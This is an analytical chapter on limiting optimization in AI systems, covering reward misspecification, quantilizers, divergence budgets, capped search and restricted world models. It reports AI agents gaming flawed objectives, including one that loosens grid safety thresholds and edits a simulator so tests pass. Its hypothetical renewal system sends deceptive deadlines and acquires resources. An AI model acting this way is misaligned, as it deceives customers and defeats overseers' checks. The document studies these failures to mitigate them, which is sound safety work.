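An agent trained entirely inside a world model can learn to rely on particular mistakes in that model. In *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained neural networks to predict what would happen next in a version of the video game Doom where monsters shoot fireballs at the player. They then trained a small controller to play inside these predictions instead of the real game.

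In early experiments, the controller found a way to move that kept the monsters in the model from ever shooting. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which retells the case, adds that the agent could also put out fireballs already in flight, which the real game doesn't allow. Such a policy usually earns a perfect score of 2,100 inside the model but does worse than random play in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber attribute this to the agent moving into situations far from the model's training data, where its predictions are wrong.

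This differs from reward hacking. In reward hacking, a false deadline does bring renewals, so the system gets the score it predicted, but people didn't want renewals obtained that way. Ha and Schmidhuber's agent didn't get the score it predicted. Better prediction removes that kind of failure but makes reward hacking easier, since the system can tell which tricks will work. A search with a poor world model is more likely to produce plans that fail, although a failed plan can still do damage, for example if a message the system expected customers to love terrifies them.

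In *World Models* (2018), Ha and Schmidhuber raised a setting called temperature, which makes the model's predictions of what happens next more random. This made the simulated game harder than the real one, and agents that did well in it generally did better in the real game too. A plan that depends on one exact mistake in the model is less likely to work when the predictions keep varying.

Fidelity is also hard to sum up in one number. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compared three trained versions of a world model on a task called TwoRoom, using the same planner and test episodes. The version with the most accurate one-step predictions was the worst at reaching distant goals, whether the planner had few steps or more. Sharper predictions may have led the planner to commit to extreme actions, which its objective did not penalise until the end. But the versions also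 differed in how much of the past they took into account, which could also explain the result, and three versions are too few to separate the two explanations.

### Better models reward longer horizons

The best planning horizon depends on how accurate the world model is. A planner's horizon can be shorter than the period over which people will judge its results, and developers usually shorten it to save computing time. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) showed in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* that a shorter horizon can also give better results when a planner has to learn its model from limited data.

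"The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy" uses the same framework as the power-seeking theorem, in which an agent moves between states and discounts later rewards. The agent is judged with a fixed discount rate γₑ, but it can plan with a lower rate γ. With γ = 0, the only optimal policy is to take the best immediate reward in every state. As γ rises, more policies could be optimal, depending on how the environment behaves. With 10 states and 2 actions, the paper's theorem implies that at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies could be optimal when γ is close enough to 1. The agent has to choose among these policies using a model with errors, and the more there are, the more likely it is to choose one that looks good only because of those errors.

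Their bound on the resulting loss has two parts. With R as the largest reward, k as the number of state-action pairs, m as the number of observations of each pair and Π as the number of policies that could be optimal at γ, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

loss ≤ R(γₑ − γ)/((1 − γₑ)(1 − γ)) + (2R/(1 − γ)²) × √(ln(2kΠ/δ)/2m)

The first part is the loss from planning short-sightedly, and it falls to zero as γ approaches γₑ. The second is the loss from planning with a flawed model, which grows with γ and shrinks with more data. The total loss is therefore lowest at some intermediate γ, which rises as the data improve.

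The bound is very loose. With γₑ = 0.99 and γ = 0.5, the first part alone is 98R, while no policy could earn more than 100R in total. The experiments are better evidence. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments with 10 states and 2 actions, and produced many datasets of 5 to 50 short trajectories for each. The best planning rate was well below 0.99 on average at every dataset size, and it rose with the amount of data in almost every environment.

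They found a similar pattern in a planner that knew the rules of its environment but could sample only a limited number of possible futures. An intermediate planning depth always worked best, and the best depth increased as the number of samples rose from 5,000 to 100,000. More search had the same effect here as more data had before, because the planner could estimate what would happen only by sampling.

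Recent systems show the same trade-off. *HaM-World* (2026) tested planners with learned models on four control tasks, and the best planning horizon on each was between 6 and 14 steps. At 20 steps, performance on three of the four tasks was 9% to 86% lower than at the planner's usual 6 steps, and planning took three to five times as long. These planners observe the real environment and plan again after every step, so they don't need accurate predictions far ahead.

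This suggests that fidelity and scope will tend to rise together even if nobody intends it. A developer who tunes the horizon for performance will choose a short one while the world model is poor and lengthen it as the model improves. In the earlier example where ten days of preparation tripled later progress, acquiring resources became worthwhile once γ exceeded about 0.896. If the best-performing γ were 0.6, the system would not acquire resources. A better world model might raise the best-performing γ past 0.896, and the system would then start acquiring resources even though the developer was only trying to improve its results.

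### Four kinds of capability, nine flawed objectives

Before his study of power-seeking in text games, Alexander Pan worked on flawed objectives. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents by reinforcement learning on proxy objectives and measured how well they did on what the researchers defined as the true one. In four simulated environments, the agents controlled some of the cars on a highway, set social distancing rules during a COVID outbreak modelled on Austin, Texas, gave insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes, or flew a plane in the Atari game Riverraid.

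The nine proxies had three kinds of flaw. Some gave the right considerations the wrong weights. Others replaced a consideration with a different measure, such as using average speed in place of commuting time. One measured the right thing over too small an area, by monitoring speed only near the point where cars merge.

| Environment | Proxy | Did the true score fall as models grew? | Sudden shift? |
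|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Uses speed instead of commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Monitors speed only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Penalises harm to health too little | No | No |
| COVID | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No | No |
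| Riverraid | Penalises shooting | No | No |
| Diabetes | Uses health risk instead of cost | Yes | No |

In five of the nine cases, larger models did worse on the true objective while doing better on the proxy. In four of those, the agent switched to a different strategy beyond a certain size, and its true score dropped sharply. For example, when the proxy was average speed, small models let their cars merge onto the highway, which slowed traffic slightly. Larger models stopped their cars on the ramp permanently, so the many cars on the highway kept moving quickly while the passengers on the ramp never got anywhere.

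The measurements on small models gave little warning. Pan and colleagues also found that proxy and true scores were positively correlated in most environments, including several where the agent later exploited the difference between them. Checking that a proxy usually agrees with the true objective is therefore not enough to rule out exploitation.

They varied the agent's capability in four ways, mostly in different environments:

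- *Model size.* They changed the number of parameters by a factor of between 100 and 10,000, which gave the results in the table.
- *Training steps.* In Riverraid, more training on the proxy that undervalued smooth movement first raised the true score and then lowered it, though making the model larger had done no such harm.
- *Action resolution.* In the traffic simulation, they rounded the agent's accelerations more or less coarsely. With finer control, the proxy score stayed about the same but the true score fell.
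- *Observation fidelity.* In the COVID simulation, they tested more of the population, which gave the agent a better picture of the outbreak. The proxy score was similar and the true score slightly lower.

Pan and colleagues call all four "optimization power", but they correspond to different parts of the loop. More training steps mean more search during training. Finer actions add new plans to those the agent can generate. Better observations give the agent better information for its decisions, so they come closest to world-model fidelity. Model size probably affects several parts at once. Pan and colleagues tested each capability except model size in only one environment, so the experiment can't show which kind matters most, or whether one makes another more harmful.

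In the monitored merge case, Pan and colleagues narrowed the objective's scope to part of the road network, and the result was worse than when it covered the whole network. The objective did not include the unmeasured roads, but the agent's actions still affected them.

Some of the cases depend heavily on what the researchers called the true objective. The larger COVID model imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. It counts as misaligned because restrictions may be unpopular before the public can see a crisis, though many people would call the policy good. The larger diabetes model reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin, which cost the patient more. The researchers priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so each avoided visit would pay for about 4,200 units, and the extra insulin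 must have been substantial.

The agents in these simulations had no one to deceive and could not gain money or access. The results show that more capable agents can exploit a flawed objective, sometimes without warning, but not whether they would lie to do it. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect harmful agents by comparing their actions with those of a trusted agent. A score of 50% is no better than guessing, and every detector they tried scored below 60% on at least one task.

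### Later tests, and a limit set by data

Later work has tested the broader claim on language models. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the true score rose and fell without sudden shifts. In Zhao and colleagues' coding experiments, more capable models had smaller gaps between visible and hidden tests, which goes against the simplest reading of Pan's result, though the gap partly reflects lack of skill.

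Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, varied search and the quality of the judge together. The judge learns from M comparisons between pairs of answers, and the divergence budget K limits how far the system may move from its original behaviour. If σ is the standard deviation of the answers' true quality, and a is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given question, the true gain can't exceed

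σ√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2aM)})

The M comparisons involve at most 2M answers. About 2aM of these are relevant to a given question, and the best of that many normally distributed draws lies about √(2 ln 2aM) standard deviations above the average. More search cannot reliably find a better answer, because the system has learned nothing about answers outside the comparisons.

Suppose a is 1 in 1,000 and M is 300,000. The data then support about 6.4 nats of divergence, which best-of-n reaches at about 1,600 candidates. With fewer candidates than that, only more search raises the bound, and with more, only more data does. In the renewal model, whether search or fidelity limits the result also depends on where the system starts.

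Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter model as the true judge and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on up to 300,000 comparisons. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation and did better than the alternatives they tried. They also report that other researchers found the same rise and fall in methods that train directly on people's preferences, without a separate judge.

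In this experiment, the system learns what people want from the data, which improves its objective but not its predictions of the world. Neither this study nor Gao's varied action resolution or observation fidelity, so both support Pan's findings about search more than Pan's findings about those two factors.

### Fixed objectives over many possible outcomes

The experiments involve flawed objectives that do limited damage. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) asks when a flawed objective would lead a very capable system to disaster. It considers "consequentialist" objectives, which score only outcomes, and assumes that the designer finalizes the objective before the system learns what it can achieve.

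Marklund and colleagues compare two kinds of ignorance. An agent that knows nothing and acts at random is useless but mostly harmless, like an untrained robot that falls over and lies on the floor. They call this agent's value the contemporary value. An agent that knows exactly how the world works but pursues an arbitrary objective is much more dangerous, because it will rearrange the world to fit that objective. They call its value the primordial value, and they count a result as catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V between the two values.

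Their main theorem gives the least information about the designer's preferences that an objective must contain to keep a fully capable agent above the threshold:

information ≥ (1/α) × [V log₂(V/ε) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − ε))]

Here ε is the primordial value plus half its standard deviation, and α is the chance that the agent can bring about the most achievable outcome. The part in brackets reflects how hard it is to identify an acceptable outcome. The factor 1/α appears because the designer doesn't know which outcomes will be possible. If only one outcome in a million is achievable, the designer has to say something useful about roughly a million acceptable outcomes before the agent is likely to find one it can reach.

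With V = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, the part in brackets is about 2.3 bits. If α is one in a million, the objective needs at least 2.3 million bits. A judgement about which of two answers is better supplies at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 2.3 million judgements, compared with the 100,000 that Gao and colleagues used.

Marklund and colleagues think the real requirement is far beyond that. In their example, a coding agent runs an energy grid, and its objective counts power outages and passed safety simulations. Most outages come from automatic shutdowns, so the agent loosens the thresholds that trigger them, then edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. The designer could forbid either trick after seeing it, but couldn't list every such trick in advance. A full record of one future for such a system might take terabytes, and the designer might need millions or billions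 of these records.

The terabyte figure is probably too high. By the paper's own formula, the information needed to identify an acceptable outcome depends on how rare acceptable outcomes are, not on how long it takes to describe one. If one outcome in a million is acceptable, identifying one takes about 20 bits. It would take terabytes only if acceptable outcomes were almost unimaginably rare, which may be true of complete futures but needs an argument.

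The theorem also assumes that learning how good one outcome is reveals nothing about how good any other is. But people generalise from one outcome to others, and so do the language models that developers build their judges on. Marklund and colleagues partly relax this assumption by grouping outcomes into families whose members are equally good. They argue that the factor 1/α would hardly change, because similar outcomes tend to be achievable together. If they were not, the factor could be much smaller. For example, if a family had a million members, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of being achievable, the chance that at least one was achievable would be 63%, and the factor would fall from a million to 1.6.

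A third assumption, which bears on scope, is that the agent in the theorem chooses among equally scored policies by a fixed ranking of the outcomes they produce. An agent whose objective gave every outcome the same score would therefore still steer the world towards some arbitrary outcome, which is catastrophic by the theorem's definition. In the renewal loop, a system indifferent between plans would more likely do whatever its proposal distribution made common, which is closer to what the harmless random agent does. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a narrow objective is dangerous in such a system.

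The agent in the theorem knows its environment exactly and always finds the best policy, so it has full fidelity and unlimited search. Marklund and colleagues also consider a weaker agent that maximises

λ × (expected proxy score) − (KL divergence from the best uninformed policies)

A small λ keeps the agent close to random behaviour, and a large one lets it use what it has learned. Goldilocks' Law is the proven result that for any amount of information, however small, there is some objective and some λ for which the agent does better than a random one. It requires only that some of the uninformed policies turn out better than others. The proof shows that a suitable objective and λ exist, but doesn't give a way to find them. λ also combines search and knowledge of the environment in a single number.

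The theorem also applies less directly to most current systems than the paper's abstract suggests. Developers usually stop training early and then fix the network's weights, so the deployed system isn't explicitly maximising anything. Marklund and colleagues leave open when such a system would behave as if it were maximising something.

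## Limiting the number of plans considered

The most direct way to limit search is to cap n, the number of candidate plans the system may evaluate. The renewal model, with full fidelity and full scope, illustrates the effect of a cap. In that model, one message in 1,000 is deceptive, and one standard deviation of score is worth 40 renewals.

| Cap on candidates (n) | Renewals from the best honest message | Chance of sending a deceptive message |
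|---|---|---|
| 10 | 362 | 0.9% |
| 100 | 400 | 7% |
| 1,000 | 430 | 33% |
| 100,000 | 475 | 99% |

Lowering the cap from 100 plans to 10 reduces renewals by 38 and makes deceptive messages about eight times rarer. The trade is favourable because the best score grows only as the square root of log n, where n is the number of plans considered, while the chance of finding a rare plan grows almost in proportion to n. A cap does little to prevent plans that the system proposes often.

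### Taylor's quantilizer

Jessica Taylor, a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), turned this idea into a rule with a guarantee. MIRI's summary of Taylor's work, *New paper* (2015), describes a *quantilizer*, which ranks the plans in a trusted base distribution by expected score and picks at random from the best fraction q. (In this section q is that fraction, not the proposal distribution.) The base might be the actions a person could take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. With q = 0.01, the renewal system could draw 10,000 messages in the style of the company's employees, rank them by predicted renewals and send one of the best 100 at random.

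The best 1% of plans now share all the probability, so each becomes 100 times as likely as before. No plan can become more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the base distribution. Let D(a) be the base probability of plan a, Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer, and h(a) the harm it does, which can't be negative. Then

expected harm = Σ Q(a)h(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a)h(a)

The bound is 1/q times the expected harm under the base distribution. The proof doesn't use the score, so the bound holds however badly the designers chose the objective.

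Suppose the base distribution produces a disastrous plan once in a million draws. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer produces one at most once in 10,000. The same setting gives a much weaker guarantee for the renewal system, where 1 message in 1,000 is deceptive and the bound is 1 in 10. Under that bound, a company that writes to 1,000 customers a week could send 100 false deadlines. The actual rate of deceptive messages in the renewal model is about 7%, because a quarter of them score too low to reach the best 1%.

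Best-of-100 obeys the same bound, since it makes no plan more than 100 times as likely as it would be in a single draw. The quantilizer scores slightly higher, at 2.7 standard deviations above the average compared with 2.5 for best-of-100. Taylor proved that no other rule with the same limit on expected harm does better.

The limit applies to useful plans as well as harmful ones. If a plan drawn from the base distribution succeeds with probability s, the quantilizer succeeds with probability at most s/q. A developer who wants reliable success has to set q no higher than s. At q = s, the probability of choosing a harmful kind of plan can be as high as h/s, where h is its probability in the base distribution. Quantilizing therefore helps only if harmful plans are much rarer in the base distribution than successful ones. The Wentworth character in Raemon's dialogue denies that this condition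 holds for hard tasks.

### When the guarantee fails

The proof assumes that unmeasured effects are never beneficial. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, examined what happens without that assumption. Suppose employees' messages cost the company an average of $0.02 each in lost trust, which the objective doesn't count. At q = 0.01, the quantilizer's messages cost at most $2 each on average. But if some messages also do up to $0.02 of uncounted good, that good can offset harm in the employees' average. The quantilizer can then select the harmful messages and leave out the good ones, which raises the limit to $3.98. If the uncounted good has no upper limit, the quantilizer has no guarantee, and only plain imitation of the base does.

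The argument for quantilizing is also weaker when the possible harm is small. If no message could do more than $1 of uncounted harm, a system that always sent the top-scoring message would lose at most $1, a better guarantee than the quantilizer's $2. Carey proves that when harm is limited in this way and good is not, the best guarantee comes from either pure optimization or pure imitation. Quantilizing makes most sense where the worst possible harm is enormous and the base distribution almost never causes it.

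Repeated decisions are harder to handle, and MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. For example, plan D, the resource-acquiring plan, might take five steps, such as asking for the sales records and then for a larger computing budget. If an employee would take each step one time in 100, they would take all five about once in ten billion attempts. A system that quantilizes each step separately with q = 0.01 can take all five every time if each step ranks in the best 1%.

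Designers could instead rank whole sequences of actions, which would keep the chance of plan D below 1 in 100 million. The system would then select from the best 1% only once, however long the sequence is. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, extends quantilization to the Markov decision processes used in the power-seeking theorem and gives an efficient algorithm. However, it assumes that the hidden harms of repeated decisions are independent, which is false for a plan whose steps do harm only in combination.

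Another worry is that a system told to settle for a good plan might build a second system that looks for the best one. MIRI's answer is that handing the decision to a maximizer may be very unlikely under the base distribution, in which case the quantilizer will rarely do it. This answer is weaker now than it was in 2015, because people routinely give tasks to AI agents, and a base distribution copied from their behaviour would include that practice.

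### Where a trusted base distribution would come from

The most obvious source is a record of what people have done. To be 95% confident that a kind of plan occurs less than once in a million, a company needs about three million examples with no plan of that kind among them. A large firm might have that many renewal messages, but nobody has three million examples of research programmes or company takeovers.

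Carey used human demonstrations of three simulated tasks, each with a flawed score. A car between two hills earned points for moving right, though the goal was to finish quickly. A hopping robot earned points for leaning forward, though the goal was to keep moving. A pinball player earned the ordinary game score, but could inflate it by trapping the ball between two bumpers. There were 901 demonstrations for the car, 3,835 for the robot and 380 for pinball. Each quantilizer was a network that Carey trained to imitate only the top-scoring demonstrations.

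Agents trained by reinforcement learning exploited the flaw in all three tasks, and the quantilizers did better than them in each. The quantilizers did clearly better than a network that imitated all the demonstrations on only one task, the hopping robot, at q = 0.01. They did somewhat worse than that network on the other two tasks, including pinball, the only one where the guarantee formally applies. The best 1% of 380 pinball games is about four games, which is very little to learn from. Most of the safety in these tests came from copying people, and selecting the best demonstrations added little to performance.

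A language model can supply far more examples than a company's records can. A comment in the LessWrong discussion *Explained simply quantilizers* suggests approximating quantilizing by keeping the best of n samples from a model that has learned to predict text but hasn't yet gone through reinforcement learning. The post *Quantilizers and Generative Models* also proposes sampling from a suitably conditioned generative model, but expresses doubt about how much quantilizing then adds. Such a model is only as trustworthy as the text it learned from, and sales copy is full of false deadlines. A reply in a discussion in the research group Forethought's newsletter calls training a quantilizer an open problem.

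A base that merely looks neutral doesn't solve this. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* analyses several decision rules, including a quantilizer whose base gives every available option the same probability. If most of those options involve avoiding shutdown, most of the base's probability will be on avoiding shutdown.

### Divergence budgets

Developers of language models usually limit optimization with a divergence budget, a cap K on the KL divergence between the system's choices and those of a reference policy. The system maximises its expected score among all policies within the cap.

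A divergence budget protects less well against rare disasters than a quantilizer does. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 makes no plan more than 100 times as likely, while a budget limits only the average logarithm of the increase over the plans the system chooses. This quantilizer has a divergence of ln 100, or 4.6 nats. Suppose a system with a budget of 4.6 nats wrongly predicts an enormous score for a plan with a base probability of 1 in a million. It can use the whole budget on that plan and choose it 38% of the time. That plan contributes 0.38 × ln 380,000, or about 4.9 nats, to the divergence, and the lower probability of all other plans subtracts 0.3.

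| Limit | Highest possible rate, from a base of 1 in a million | Highest possible rate, from a base of 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 |
| Best-of-100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 |
| Divergence budget of 4.6 nats | 38% | 75% |

These worst cases occur only if a plan has an extremely high predicted score. Carey makes the related point that methods that maximise a weighted sum of score and resemblance to people can lose an unlimited amount if the score is wrong.

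### How much search the data can support

Aouad and colleagues addressed the question of how large the divergence budget should be. Their upper limit on the true gain, σ√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2aM)}), grows with the square root of the budget K until K reaches the logarithm of the relevant preference data. (M is the number of comparisons, a the relevant share of answers and σ the spread of true quality.)

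The limit combines two arguments. The first assumes that true quality follows a normal distribution. A policy within K nats of the reference then can't gain more than K/t + tσ²/2 for any positive t. This bound is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). The second argument uses the fact that the system can gain only from answers that appear in the comparisons. The same kind of calculation, with ln(1 + 2aM) in place of K, gives the other half of the formula.

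Aouad and colleagues also prove that a system can come close to the limit. In their proof, the system compares every pair among about √(2M) answers, which uses all M comparisons and reveals the full ranking of those answers. For large budgets and datasets, the best system gains at least σ√(2 × min{K, ln(a√(2M))}), which is within a factor of about √2 of the upper limit.

They advise setting K near ln(aM), because a smaller budget wastes data and a larger one risks optimizing for the judge's mistakes. In the earlier example, 300,000 comparisons supported about 1,600 candidates. Three million would support about 8.7 nats, or 16,000 candidates, but the extra data and search would raise the limit on the gain only from 3.6σ to 4.2σ.

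Aouad and colleagues took 1,000 questions that people had put to chatbots, sampled 600 answers to each from a small language model and grouped them into 300 pairs per question. They trained judges on 600 to 300,000 of these pairs, then applied best-of-n to 128 new questions with up to 8,192 candidate answers each. For each judge, they recorded the highest true gain at any n.

For the smallest judge, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in that highest gain, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. This is strong evidence that the gain grows very slowly with data, but it isn't enough to distinguish √(log M) from log M, although √(log M) fit better for the two larger judges. When the researchers added noise that flipped a third of the labels, the fit dropped to about 95% or 96%.

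Each of these fits uses the best n for its judge, so they test only the data half of the formula, not whether the best n falls where the formula puts it. The theorem also doesn't show that search beyond the limit does harm. It assumes a judge that makes the best possible use of the data, and with such a judge extra search only stops helping. The evidence of harm comes from experiments with imperfect judges, such as those by Gao and colleagues.

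If the formula holds, capping the number of candidate plans at the level the data support does not reduce quality, but that cap may still be too high to be safe. With 1,600 candidates, a plan with a base rate of 1 in a million can have up to about a 1 in 600 chance of being chosen, and there is no longer any guarantee for the renewal system's deceptive messages.

### What extra computation at runtime adds

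Before capping the number of plans, a developer can estimate how much the cap would lower the best plan's score. Li, Qian and Mou (2026), in *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, found that the highest scores of a language model's answers closely followed the tail of a normal distribution, even when the rest of the distribution was lopsided. A small sample is therefore enough to estimate that normal distribution's mean μ and standard deviation σ. The expected best score of N answers is μ + σE(N), where E(N) is the expected best of N standard normal draws. The method predicts a reward model's scores, and these may differ from the answers' true quality.

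Li and colleagues also describe a search that gets more from the same number of samples. The system writes several openings, completes each one a few times, estimates which opening can produce the best completions and spends the remaining samples there. For example, with 1,000 samples, it could try 10 openings with 50 completions each and give the remaining 500 to the best opening. This can make any one answer up to 10 × 550, or 5,500, times as likely, while best-of-1,000 can make it at most 1,000 times as likely. A cap on the number of candidates therefore needs a rule about how the system may choose them.

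The accuracy gained from a few extra attempts depends on how the system chooses among them. In *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five low-cost models on 350 tasks in mathematics, programming, office-style work across several apps, and computer terminals. On the 100 programming tasks, the models could choose between programs either by running them on public example tests or by reading them. Hidden tests then determined whether the chosen program was correct.

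| Model | One program | Best of two by public tests | Best of three by the model's own judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 99% | 99% | 96% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 91% | 97% | 69% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 87% | 91% | 81% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 76% | 82% | 75% |
| GLM-5 | 66% | 81% | 55% |

Much of the loss in the last column came from judges that returned no usable choice. When Yang and colleagues kept the first available program in those cases, the average result went from 8.6 points below that of a single program to 3.6 points above it. They also used public tests to select from the saved sets of three. Out of 500 attempts, one program was correct 419 times, the best of two 450 times and the best of three 453 times, so a cap of two would have meant only three fewer correct programs than a cap of three.

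The public tests give the system new information about the programs it has written, which the formula of Aouad and colleagues doesn't account for. Mathematics has no such check, and the gains there were mostly smaller. Generating three answers and then judging them raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 77% to 87%, at more than three times the cost, but changed the other models' accuracy by between −2 and +5 points.

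In office work, where an agent can't undo an action, the models compared plans before carrying one out. DeepSeek's success rate rose only from 49% to 51%, while Claude Opus 5.5, a stronger model, reached 93% in a single attempt. Results for several of the weaker models mainly reflect planning stages that failed to run properly, so they don't measure the value of comparing plans.

Agents keep improving when they work for much longer, but at a falling rate. In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) ran four coding agents on 14 open-ended problems, such as speeding up a program, for up to 100 million tokens per session. They compared the best solutions found at different points and converted the results into Elo ratings, the system used in chess, where a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning.

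Independent attempts provide an exact baseline for how performance improves with more attempts. If one system makes n attempts and another makes m, the best attempt is equally likely to be any of the n + m, so the odds that the first system made it are n to m. Every tenfold increase in attempts is therefore worth 400 Elo points. The agents, which build on their own earlier work, often beat this rate at first. By the largest budgets all four had fallen below it, though they were still improving. A lack of room for improvement in the tasks does not explain this, because leading human contestants in programming contests of 10 to 14 days improved faster than the baseline.

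Elo ratings measure how often one result beats another, not by how much. If plans' scores are normally distributed, the best of 1,000 plans beats the best of 100 ten times out of eleven, but on average it scores only 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.5. A cap on the number of plans that lowers the Elo rating by hundreds of points may therefore make the chosen plan only slightly worse.

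Limiting session length sometimes improves the result. On a packing puzzle, the agent's rate of improvement dropped below the yardstick after 38 million tokens. Liu and colleagues therefore split a budget of 100 million tokens into three sessions and kept the best solution. This beat one long session by 264 points, which means winning about four times out of five, and beat ten short sessions by 355 points. They suggest that in a long session the agent commits early to one approach and can't escape it. The turning point differs between tasks, and finding it took a full set of test runs.

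Limiting a model's time doesn't directly limit how much it searches. In *Timely Machine*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models of different sizes the same number of seconds to play text-based games. In one game with instant responses, a model with 8 billion parameters beat models with 14 and 32 billion, because it was faster and could take more turns. When each response took about 50 seconds, the largest model won.

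### Training in place of search

A developer can make up for a cap on runtime search with more training. Andy Jones found in 2021 that a board game program with more training needs less search to play equally well. For a planner, the extra training changes the proposal distribution, and plans that score highly by deceiving people may become more common. A quantilizer built on the new model would still limit each plan's probability to 1/q times its base rate, but a kind of plan that used to appear once in a million proposals might now appear once in a hundred.

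## Limiting what the system can predict

A renewal system that can't predict how customers react to a deadline has no reason to invent one, however many messages it compares. Developers could therefore limit the world model instead of the search, for example by withholding knowledge of people, the system's own situation, or a particular dangerous subject.

Partly limiting what the system can predict also helps. In the renewal model with 100,000 candidates, halving the world model's fidelity lowers the chance of a deceptive message from 99% to 21%. Reducing fidelity to a third lowers the chance to about 5%, or to about 16% if there are 100 million candidates.

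### No knowledge of people

Kumar and Garrabrant argued in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019) that safety researchers should put more effort into AI systems that don't model people. Systems model people when they learn what people want or approve of, or when they imitate human thinking. Most practical safety proposals at the time relied on models of people, because these let a system work out what its designers want.

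The main argument for this limit is about how people check a system's work. Suppose engineers ask an AI system to design the public transport of a new city. They test it on data from invented cities, and the designs look good to them. If the system knows nothing about people, this is fairly strong evidence that the designs are good. But if it has learned what engineers approve of, the designs may look good only because the system fitted them to the engineers' taste.

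Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of the designs a system might produce are good and that every good design looks good. If 0.1% of the bad designs also look good, 91% of the designs that pass inspection are good. If the system knows what impresses engineers and 5% of its bad designs look good, only 17% of those that pass are good.

Keeping the system ignorant of people doesn't entirely remove this problem. When engineers reject a flawed design, they repair the system and try again, which favours systems whose flaws they don't notice. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this selection pressure to be weaker than the pressure from a system that searches for approval directly.

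They also worry about programming mistakes. If a mistake reverses the sign of an objective built on people's preferences, the system pursues what people like least. The same mistake in a puzzle-solving system only produces bad solutions to puzzles.

Ignorance of people prevents a system from deceiving them, because it can't forecast their reactions, but it prevents only some kinds of resource acquisition. Plan D requires the sales team's customer records, and the system can't predict whether a manager will hand them over. But taking over an idle server may depend only on how computers respond.

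A stricter proposal, called STEM AI, is to train a system only on problems in mathematics, science and engineering, and to inspect its internal workings for signs that it is modelling anything else. Such a system might still build a second system that does model people. It also couldn't help researchers make other AI systems safe, because that work involves thinking about people.

One objection is that most useful work involves people. Kumar and Garrabrant concede that even their transport example does, because passengers have to use the network. A system that can't predict passengers might place a station beyond an unlit underpass, because its forecast wouldn't show that people avoid that route after dark. The engineers could add a rule about lighting, but they would have to think of every such rule themselves. Even abstract puzzles contain a little information about the people who set them.

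Kumar and Garrabrant conclude that designers should either model people very well or not at all, and decide early which to do. Partial ignorance seems to be better in the renewal model, but that model includes only deceptive messages. A system that half understands customers would also be worse at choosing honest messages.

### No knowledge of the system's own situation

Developers could also leave the system itself out of its world model. In *AGI safety from first principles*, Ngo suggests that an advanced model of physics or language trained on abstract, third-person data might lack a model of itself.

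The renewal system would then have no reason to choose plan D, or to hide a goal until training ends. But it could still send customers the false deadline, because whether that works depends only on them.

Carlsmith thinks people could probably get a lot of useful intellectual work from systems that lack this kind of awareness. He also suggests splitting an agent's work between separate modules, though he warns that the combined agent may still be dangerous.

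This kind of ignorance is hard to maintain in an agent that works on computers. A coding agent needs to know which files it can change and how much memory it has. It can also read configuration files that show which machine it runs on and where its actions are logged.

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes an experiment that comes close to removing this knowledge. The researchers trained language models on 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of higher-quality text. For some models, they used a keyword list to remove discussion of AI from the training text. Those models gave fewer misaligned answers than models trained on the unfiltered text.

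Adding synthetic examples of AI systems behaving well, at about 1% of the training text, reduced misaligned answers far more than filtering alone did. Synthetic examples of AI systems behaving badly raised the rate only modestly, and did not raise it on questions drawn from textbooks. The experiment measured how the models tended to answer, not how much they knew about their own situation. It still suggests that developers may gain more by teaching a system how AI should behave than by keeping it ignorant of AI.

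### Filtering training data

Developers can also remove a system's knowledge of a specific dangerous subject, such as how to break into computers. The system is then less likely to generate a plan to steal computing power that way, or to predict that such a plan would work.

In *Deep Ignorance*, the most thorough test of this approach, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and tried to keep them ignorant of facts related to biological weapons. They compiled keywords from 24,453 relevant documents and flagged any training document that contained at least two of the keywords. The stricter filter discarded every flagged document, which removed about 8% of the main training text and 9% of the text for a shorter final stage. In a milder version, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the final stage, and the researchers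 discarded about 5% of that stage's text.

The filtered models did no better than chance on questions about the subject when they couldn't compare the possible answers side by side. They did about as well as an unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge, reading and common sense. They also withstood 10,000 steps of further training on 305 million tokens of text about the subject, over ten times as much as models protected by methods applied after training.

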